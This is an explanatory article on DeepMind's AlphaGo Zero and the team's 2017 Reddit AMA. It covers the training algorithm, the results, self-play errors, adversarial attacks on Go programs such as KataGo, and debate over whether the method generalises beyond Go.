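# The 2017 Reddit AMA by DeepMind's AlphaGo team

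## The AMA and the program it was about

On 18 October 2017 DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, published a description of AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go and played it better than any human. The same week two of its makers, David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, answered questions about it on Reddit in an AMA, short for "Ask me anything", a format in which users post questions for a guest. The program raised questions beyond Go: whether a system that learns only from its own games can correct its own errors, whether the method would work on other problems, and whether such fast progress brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. This account draws on DeepMind's papers and posts, interviews and reports from the time, not on the thread itself.

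Silver led the work on AlphaGo. When he received the 2019 ACM Computing Prize, *Playing With, and Against, Computers* in Communications of the ACM described him as the head of DeepMind's reinforcement learning group. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, which in Go is based on winning or losing the game. Schrittwieser told The Stack Overflow Podcast that his time at DeepMind began with AlphaGo. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, a Chess.com article, includes a photograph of the two that DeepMind posted on Twitter before the AMA.

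Scientists had been holding AMAs on Reddit for a few years. McCloskey (2018), in *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything*, recalls that the site's general science forum began a series in January 2014, with Stephen Hawking among the guests, and that readers could question a study's methodology and get a full reply from a leading researcher within minutes. The DeepMind pair went to a more specialised forum, r/MachineLearning. TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016* describes readers ranging from veteran researchers to beginners, and ranks an AMA by Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, first among the year's most popular posts. The forum was growing quickly. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* lists 106,000 members for 2017 and 34,000 for 2016, figures that look like yearly additions rather than totals.

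DeepMind was not releasing the program's code, so readers had a practical reason to want to question the team. In *AlphaGo second paper released*, a thread on a Go players' forum, pookpooi (2017) reported this and mentioned that people were already asking in the AMA about komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. The answer, which reached the forum within a day or so, was that White wins 55% of games under Chinese rules by AlphaGo's estimate.

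### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) write in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the game had been so hard for computers because the number of possible continuations is enormous and it is difficult to judge from a position who is ahead.

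The first AlphaGo addressed each difficulty with a neural network. A policy network gave every move a probability, which narrowed the search, and a value network estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the policy network on human experts' moves and then refined it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, both networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. The search got a second estimate of who was ahead from rollouts, which are fast, rough games played from the position being evaluated to the end.

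*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the *Nature* paper of October 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, distinguishes four versions of AlphaGo. The first, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the program the following January in *AlphaGo*, a post by Silver and Hassabis (2016). The second, AlphaGo Lee, had larger networks and a value network that learned from AlphaGo's own fast games. It beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The third, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017, and in May it defeated Ke Jie, then the world number one, in Wuzhen, China.

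On 27 May, in *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced that Wuzhen had been AlphaGo's last match event, released 50 games it had played against itself, and promised one more paper later that year. *Nature* had already received the paper on 7 April, before the games in Wuzhen, according to the journal's dates, which a user copied into pookpooi's thread.

That paper describes the fourth version, AlphaGo Zero, which did not play in any of these matches. In its published evaluation, it played only other programs.

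### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Master already used most of the new methods, but its training began with human games, while Zero's began with random moves. Zero then trained in a loop in which a search found better moves than the network chose alone, the network learned to imitate the search, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

The network receives the board as a stack of 17 grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and at each of the seven preceding turns. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last grid shows whose turn it is, with all ones for Black and all zeros for White. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating an earlier position, and it needs the colour because the board doesn't show komi, the points White receives for moving second.

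Where earlier versions had two networks, Zero has one with two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position with its recent history, and θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a v of 0.2 amounts to a 60% chance of winning. The network processes the input through 20 or 40 residual blocks, groups of layers that detect local patterns and add what they compute to their input. This addition makes very deep networks easier to train.

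To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of continuations. At every step it takes the move a with the highest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has so far neglected:

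U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's probability for the move, N counts how often simulations have taken it, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, and c_puct is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses no rollouts. The resulting probabilities become the P of the new branches. The search then includes the resulting value in the average Q of every move on the path to that position and adds one to each move's N.

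After the simulations, each move gets a search probability π proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is its visit count. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most-visited move. At τ = 1 they are proportional to the visit counts, and when τ is near zero the most-visited move gets nearly all the probability.

An invented position shows how this produces a good training target from a poor initial preference. Suppose that only three moves matter, A, B and C, and that the network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the search finds average values of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.12. Let c_puct be 2. If the first 100 simulations are split in proportion to the network's probabilities, with 60, 30 and 10 visits, the three bonuses are almost equal (0.20, 0.19 and 0.18), so the next simulation goes to B, which has the highest average. B's bonus shrinks as its visits increase,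 so the search occasionally returns to A or C. If the averages hold steady, the 1,600 visits settle at about 320, 1,200 and 80, because at those counts all three moves have the same total of 0.22. At τ = 1 the search probabilities are therefore 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The network, which gave A twice the probability of B, now has a training target that gives B nearly four times the probability of A.

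The program plays whole games against itself this way. For the first 30 moves τ is 1, which keeps the openings varied, and after that the program always plays the most-visited move. Random noise added to the probabilities at the root of each search gives every legal move some chance of being tried. The program resigns hopeless games to save computing time, but DeepMind switched resignation off in a tenth of games to check that fewer than 5% of the games it would have resigned were still winnable. The program stores every position with the search probabilities π at that point and the game's result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 otherwise.

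Training adjusts θ so as to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's actual result z and the network's prediction v. In the second term, πᵀ log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. Because of the minus sign, the term is smallest when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, ‖θ‖², multiplied by a small constant c, which DeepMind set at 0.0001. It discourages extreme parameter values, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

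In the invented position, the middle term starts at 1.12, using natural logarithms, and could fall to 0.69 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network had put v at 0.1, the value term would be 0.81 if the player won and 1.21 if the player lost.

After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind's system tested the updated network in 400 games against the best network so far. The updated network replaced the previous best in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty, so the threshold rejected most updates that were not real improvements.

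The whole loop is policy iteration, an old reinforcement learning scheme that alternates between estimating how good the current way of playing is and improving it. Silver and colleagues' contribution was to use tree search for both steps inside the training loop. But the search relies on the network's own values, so a position that the network misjudges badly enough can mislead the search too. Silver calls a lasting error of this kind a "delusion".

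### The results, and how to read them

DeepMind trained Zero twice from scratch. The first run used the 20-block network, lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours it won 100–0 against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same two-hour time limits as that match. The second run used the 40-block network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

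Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move and converted the results into Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them.

| Version | Training began with | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 176 GPUs (graphics chips) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 48 TPUs (Google's neural-network chips) | 3,739 |
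| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The 89–11 score offers a check on these numbers. On the usual Elo formula a player who is D points stronger should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Zero's lead over Master is 327 points, which gives 87%. The observed 89% is well within the luck of a hundred games, and it comes from a separate set of games at a much slower pace, so the agreement is reassuring. (The paper prints the formula with the exponential function in place of a power of ten, which would predict only 69%. That must be a slip, since the same paper equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, and only the base-ten version comes close to that.)

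A score of 100–0 is harder to convert into a rating difference. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game would win all 100 games about one time in twenty, so the result shows that the three-day program was at least about 600 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, but not how many more.

None of this translates directly into strength against people. Ratings based only on games between related programs are too high, so Silver and colleagues included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to lower them. Silver made a similar point in the AMA, in an answer about handicaps, the extra stones given to a weaker player at the start. According to the copy of his answer in *AlphaGo second paper released*, AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones and win, and AlphaGo Lee could do the same against AlphaGo Fan. But Silver warned against applying this to human opponents, because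 a program that trains by self-play is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself".

Doing without human games may explain only part of AlphaGo Zero's gain in strength. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give most of the credit to the new training algorithm, though they say the simpler inputs and the single network also helped. The paper's experiments suggest that the network's design mattered more than that. The team trained four networks on one fixed set of Zero's self-play games and varied only the architecture. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around another 600. Elo gains from different experiments don't add up exactly, but these are large compared with the 1,446 points that separate the final Zero from AlphaGo Lee.

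Two other comparisons test the effect of human data more directly. One is the match with Master, which shared Zero's architecture and training algorithm. Master also kept some handcrafted inputs and the rollouts, so the 327-point gap can't be attributed to human data alone. In the other, cleaner comparison, the team trained the same 20-block architecture to predict expert moves from a large archive of human games. The resulting player was better at first, but Zero overtook it within 24 hours. By the end of the three-day run, Zero was the stronger player but played less like a human expert. Its network correctly predicted 49.0% of professionals' moves, against 54.3% for the human-trained network, though it was better at predicting who would win those games.

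The search still mattered a great deal after training. When the 40-day network played the move it ranked highest, without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. The search added another 2,130 points.

Four TPUs were enough for Zero to play a match, but training it took far more. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, who called Zero one of the biggest advances so far in applied reinforcement learning, blurred this difference in *A big step for AI*, the commentary that *Nature* printed with the paper. He listed the four TPUs alongside the three days of training, as if four chips had sufficed for both. At 0.4 seconds a move and, say, 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games would take about 4,500 days to play one after another. To fit them into three days, DeepMind must have had something like 1,500 games running at once. Updating the network occupied another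 64 GPU workers. A forum user who followed a talk in Taiwan by Aja Huang, one of the paper's authors, reported in *AlphaGo second paper released* that the training had used 2,000 TPUs. The report is second-hand and machine-translated, but the figure is the right order of magnitude.

### What "without human knowledge" leaves in

Silver and colleagues carefully explain the strong claim in the paper's title. They list everything about Go that the program had from the start, because these are the things one would have to replace for another game. DeepMind did this within two months for AlphaZero, a version that also plays chess and shogi.

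The largest item is the rules. Zero had a perfect simulator that determined which moves were legal, what the board looked like after a move, and who had won a finished game, so it did not have to discover these by experiment. The tree search used the simulator at every step. The team chose to train Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, a variant that can score any final position mechanically, because people usually stop a game of Go once they agree on which points each side owns, and that doesn't work for a program that begins with random play.

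The shape of the board is also built in. The network takes its input as a 19 by 19 image, and its layers detect patterns among neighbouring points, which suits Go because a stone's survival depends on the stones next to it. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so DeepMind used both to multiply the training data and had the search evaluate positions in randomly chosen orientations.

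The list of Go knowledge mostly leaves out the designers' decisions. The residual architecture came from image recognition, where other researchers had already shown that it worked. The team tuned the search's parameters, such as the exploration constant, automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. For the 40-day run, it tuned them again using the network from the three-day run. "Starting from scratch" is true of the network's parameters but less true of the project, which built on two years of work on AlphaGo.

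The program had no advice on how to play well. Silver and colleagues even dropped a safeguard that all previous Go programs had used, a ban on filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Zero had to learn for itself that this is usually suicidal. Three hours into training, it was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups would survive. It discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals study, and later came to prefer variations that no one had seen before. Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association, quoted in the American Go E-Journal (2017), were somewhat reassured that its opening and endgame play had converged on human practice, but found some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious".

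Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Ladders are capturing sequences that can zigzag across the whole board. People learn to read them in their first lessons, but Zero learned them only much later in its training.

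## Does self-play correct its own errors?

When DeepMind's team went to Seoul in March 2016 for the match with Lee Sedol, it knew that in about one game in five, AlphaGo misjudged a position and went on misjudging it for tens of moves. Silver described these delusions as holes in the program's knowledge in *David Silver*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. AlphaGo seemed to play far above any human level except when it had a delusion, which could lose it the game, so Silver predicted a 4–1 win. If each game has a one-in-five chance of a delusion and a delusion always loses the game, 4–1 is indeed the most likely score, at 41%, ahead of 5–0 at 33%.

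Lee won only the fourth game. AlphaGo was doing well until Lee, playing White, wedged a stone near the centre of the board at move 78. Commentators thought the move brilliant and AlphaGo's reply a mistake, according to Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. The program's evaluation took another eight moves to reflect the mistake. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as explaining on Twitter that the value network put AlphaGo's chances at about 70% at move 79, and that the figure "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

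AlphaGo's search had probably examined Lee's move very little. In the Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that AlphaGo had given the move a probability below 1 in 10,000. The search used a bonus proportional to that probability, much like the U term in AlphaGo Zero. With c_puct at 2, an untried move at 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.008 after 1,600 simulations, on a scale where values run from −1 to +1. Such a small bonus can keep the search from examining the move, in which case the search can hardly correct the network's estimate of it.

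In the fifth game the team made the opposite mistake. AlphaGo predicted throughout that it would win, but the team was convinced that it was deluded again. They realised only in the last few moves that its prediction was correct. Silver concluded that designers should trust a system once its judgement exceeds their own. But the two games show how hard it is to tell a delusion from a correct evaluation during play.

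### Silver's remedy and his prediction

Silver told Communications of the ACM that DeepMind had tried many fixes for delusions, and that relying more on trial and error finally worked. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he traced the errors partly to the human games and partly to the search and the learning algorithm. He thought the program had to find its own errors through more reinforcement learning, and that more human knowledge would not fix them because hand-fed knowledge tends to make a system brittle.

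In AlphaGo Zero, the value term of the loss function corrects errors. If positions the network rates highly keep ending in defeat, training lowers v, the predicted outcome, until it matches the results.

Silver's best evidence is a test on 100 positions that had caused delusions, or misjudgments. By the end of training, AlphaZero judged all of them correctly without special practice on them. When the team restarted training from new random parameters, the program overcame the same delusions in roughly the same order. So self-play repairs many errors unaided. But because DeepMind had chosen the positions beforehand, the test could not reveal errors that only the new program made.

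Silver also offered what he called a falsifiable hypothesis, that if someone ran AlphaZero with more computing power than was available in 2020, the new version would beat the old one 100–0. A couple of years later, a still larger run would beat that version by the same score, and so on for at least the rest of his life. Perfect play limits how far this can go, but Silver considered it out of reach because Go has about 10^170 positions and the universe only about 10^80 atoms. That comparison doesn't fully settle whether the pattern would hold, because a program can play well from an empty board without knowing every position, and winning just one game in a hundred against its successor would break the pattern.

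Lex Fridman, the host, asked whether correcting one error might introduce others. Silver agreed that it does, but argued that the program still makes progress because self-improvement in a two-player game leads towards minimax play, the best possible play against a perfect opponent. He said this guarantee assumes a program with enough capacity, such as a table with an entry for every position. A neural network uses the same parameters for all positions, so correcting its evaluation of one can worsen its evaluation of another.

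Even in small games the guarantee can be a poor guide to practice. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on two games for which an exact solver can name the best moves. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, the program agreed with the solver on 79% of moves but did not get through any of 60 games without an error. Its first error usually came within the first few moves. (The solver prefers quicker wins, so some of these errors may only have delayed a victory, but in a sample game the program repeatedly let a won position slip.)

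The other game was Chomp, in which players take turns biting off part of a rectangular grid, and whoever must take the poisoned corner loses. On square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, the program found every winning move in the sample games. On a 10 by 11 board, it found fewer than half. Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded the solver's moves, and the program played all 60 games on that board flawlessly. The network could evidently represent the right moves but had not learned them through self-play. In Connect Four, the same term raised agreement with the solver to only 85%, and the program still played no flawless games. The experiment compared only the final networks, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

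### Cycles, forgetting and tree search

Self-play can also go in circles, besides progressing slowly. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and each new version learns to beat the one before it. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor 100–0, as in Silver's prediction, but the fourth is no better than the first.

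Forgetting can produce the same result. When a strategy disappears from a program's games, the network stops training on the reply to it, and later training can overwrite what it had learned. An old remedy is to train each version against a mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the average play then settles at playing each move one-third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

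Go has no simultaneous moves and no hidden information, so every position has a best move, and a perfect player would never be part of a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Imperfect players can still form such cycles. The risk is greatest for a program that learns directly from results, because it reinforces whatever happened to beat its current opponent.

Tree search gives some protection. Anthony, Tian and Barber explained why in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which presented Expert Iteration, a method they developed at University College London independently of AlphaGo Zero. It is essentially AlphaGo Zero's loop, with the tree search as the "expert" and the network as its "apprentice". The search examines several possible replies to a move before recommending it, including some that the current opponent would not choose. A trick that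 works against only one opponent should therefore fail in the search, so the network should not learn it.

Anthony and colleagues tested Expert Iteration on a 9 by 9 board at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They compared it with REINFORCE, the algorithm that the first AlphaGo used to improve its policy network through self-play. Over five training runs, Expert Iteration produced stronger networks faster, improved at every iteration and varied little from run to run. It didn't need AlphaGo Zero's test that each new network beat the last.

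This makes simple cycling an unlikely problem for AlphaGo Zero. But Hex on a small board is a modest test, and steadily rising ratings would not reveal a weakness that none of the rated programs could exploit. The search also relies on the network to suggest moves. If the network gives the refutation of a bad move almost no probability, as it did with Lee's wedge, the search may never find it. Both sides in self-play then miss the refutation, so the player who should lose keeps winning and the results confirm the network's mistaken evaluation. The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's move selection offers some protection, but finding one good move by chance isn't enough when the refutation takes a long, precise sequence.

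### Attacks on AlphaZero and KataGo

A harder test is to train a second program solely to beat the first. Schrittwieser, one of the two AMA guests, took part in such a test at DeepMind, described in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a new AlphaZero to play Go, stopped its training, and let an attacking program learn from games against it. During its search, the attacker could use AlphaZero's own network to predict the replies. The attacker learned to beat AlphaZero however many simulations AlphaZero used, though learning took longer when AlphaZero used more.

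The attacker's wins depended on how computers score Go. It played on until the board was almost full, and when both sides passed, the rules counted dead stones that human players would have removed. People would have awarded these games to AlphaZero. But AlphaZero was still wrong about the result under the rules in use, because it predicted a win until the end. Timbers and colleagues suspected that it had forgotten what it learned from such crowded boards, which it had probably encountered only at the very start of its training.

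Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness in KataGo that does not depend on scoring. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, with some additions such as handcrafted inputs. The researchers could run its network on any position but couldn't inspect its parameters. They trained an adversary network, starting from random play, against a series of frozen KataGo networks, from weak to strong and with increasing amounts of search.

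Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, again under computer scoring. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained against the protected version, exposed a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's error is a delusion in exactly Silver's sense, because it estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

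The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation). That much search already makes KataGo far stronger than any human. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is a very weak Go player that loses to human amateurs. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Other researchers had argued that such circles become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go, and Wang and colleagues found one that includes a superhuman program. A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones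 at the start.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This gradually made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

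In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would work. They first attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more of these positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of training, in which it learned to beat each new adversary before the next one learned to beat it. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for deciding whether stones are safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups.

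The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries that used the ring attack. The lower rate for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that did the work.

| Version of KataGo or defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
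| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates depend on how long each adversary trained as well as on the defence, so small differences between rows mean little. The last adversary in the arms race needed 26% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. Another, trained from an early checkpoint, needed less than 5% and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defences increased the computing power that attacks needed but did not prevent them. A further adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo would pointlessly give up two stones, and the rule against repeating positions would then bar it from recapturing. That attack won 91%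 of games at 512 visits and worked less well against deeper search.

Silver's principle holds in part. Once the losing positions appeared in KataGo's games, reinforcement learning corrected the errors quickly, and defending against any one fixed adversary took little compute. But ordinary self-play had not produced those positions in the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on a single graphics chip. The corrections also worked poorly against variants of the attack that a human would find no harder to handle.

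Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program whose opponent always shares its strength and habits may have little incentive to explore strange positions. They reached this view mainly by elimination, after the vision transformer had also failed, and did not train a comparable program by another method. Deep learning in general could also be the cause. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding attacks with less computing power so that a program can practise against many more of them. In their repeated rounds of attack and defence, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

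Before these experiments, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that some extra training would remove, or so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The results so far don't fully match either possibility. New attacks kept succeeding, but most of them exploited the same kind of ring, as though the network had never properly learned one concept.

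### From KataGo to AlphaGo Zero

A program can be strong on average but unreliable in the worst case. Elo ratings and 100–0 scores measure strength only against the opponents that took part, as Silver pointed out in the AMA when he warned about handicaps. His prediction could come true in full even if every version in the series lost to the same trick.

Any imperfect program must lose to some line of play, as a defender of self-play could point out. Timbers and colleagues note that by the strictest worst-case measure, a strong chess program with one obscure weakness is no better than one that always resigns, so they proposed considering how hard the weakness is to find. KataGo did badly by that standard. Training the original ring adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A person could copy the adversary's method, and novices can easily learn to defend against it.

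AlphaGo Zero probably had a similar weakness. The adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Both are open programs built on DeepMind's published methods. People have since used the ring attack to beat both, as well as other leading programs. Because the error appears in so many separately trained networks, it is unlikely to be specific to KataGo's design.

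The win rates against KataGo can't be applied to AlphaGo Zero, because they depend on the particular network, the amount of search and the attacker's training. They are also consistent with Silver's report that the 100 old delusions disappeared, since a program can be free of those and still have others. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so outside researchers could not train an adversary against it, and none of its opponents in DeepMind's published tests had trained to find its weaknesses.

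## Does the method work beyond Go?

DeepMind expected AlphaGo Zero's method to be useful far beyond board games. According to KPBS's *Computer Learns To Play Go At Superhuman Levels 'Without Human Knowledge'* (2017), the company said in a written statement that "nothing in the AlphaGo Zero algorithm is specific to the game of Go". It was already applying the algorithm to other problems that involve a sequence of decisions, though it gave no results for them, and was "confident that this approach is generalisable to a large number of domains".

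Silver and Hassabis were more guarded in DeepMind's announcement, naming protein folding, energy use and new materials only as areas that might benefit if similar techniques worked on other "structured problems". In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), Hassabis added drug discovery and quantum chemistry, and hoped for a material that would conduct electricity perfectly at room temperature. Tim Salimans, a researcher at OpenAI, said in the same article that the method was not general enough to apply directly to such problems, but could be a first step towards solving them.

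These claims were about the learning method, not the program trained to play Go. The question was whether the same loop of search and training would work if researchers started it afresh on another problem, such as protein folding.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, doubted that DeepMind had shown that its method works beyond Go. He told NPR, in a story that KPBS republished, that the design contained the programmers' "implicit knowledge" about how to build machines for problems like Go. He said DeepMind would have to show the algorithm learning other kinds of problems from scratch to prove its claim.

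A few months later, Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the objection in full. He treated the abilities of a person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. AlphaGo Zero started with tree search, the rules of Go and a network designed for a board.

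Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen pixels and the score, without built-in rules or tree search. He suspected that it would fail at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its extra built-in structure. He had no experiment to cite, but AlphaGo Zero's results give the inference some support, since the trained network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan when it played without search.

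Marcus also used his argument to predict that the method would work for two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, and would become less effective the more a problem differed from such games. He thought a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had.

### What the method needs

The search depends on predicting the result of each move, which the rules of Go determine exactly. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all these successes came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn basic physics in a simulator, but simulators miss the details of touching surfaces, so the arm still needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Small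 errors also accumulate when a program looks far ahead. A simulator that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 50 steps of a sequence right only about 60% of the time.

The method also needs a clear outcome to learn from. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that the method would not work for understanding language or for robotics, partly because those tasks have no such outcome. Even when an outcome can be measured, it may be the wrong one to aim for. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to engage people on Twitter. It learned to use racist insults because they engaged people most, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

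Finally, practice must be quick. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. A robot arm that took one minute per attempt would need more than nine years to make that many attempts.

In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at poker, a game with hidden information. It had learned by playing against itself, but it used different algorithms from AlphaGo's.

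### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind published its first test of the method beyond Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board, suit the network less well than Go. The network's layers combine information from neighbouring squares, but a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Pawns move only forwards, so, unlike in Go, a rotated position is not equivalent to the original.

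The team simplified the training loop by updating one network continuously instead of testing whether each version beat the last. AlphaZero estimated the expected result, with a draw counting as zero, instead of the probability of winning. It ran 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. It used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise, which depended on each game's typical number of legal moves.

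AlphaZero also stopped using rotations and reflections, even for Go, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Marcus took their absence from the chess program as a sign that human knowledge still guided the design, but in this respect at least, the method depended less on knowledge of Go than he supposed.

Each match consisted of 100 games at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | AlphaZero's training time |
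|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours |

If a draw counts as half a win, the usual Elo formula puts AlphaZero about 100 points ahead of Stockfish, 400 ahead of Elmo and 70 ahead of the three-day AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero didn't play the stronger 40-day version.

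The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but 5,000 TPUs were generating its games, so the same work would have taken a single TPU more than two years. It played 44 million games of chess in its full nine hours of training.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with a general learning architecture but not with transfer between games, because a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

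Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, criticised the conditions behind the chess result. Stockfish used 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed. Romstad said this was too little. He also complained that the fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions, and that DeepMind had used a year-old version.

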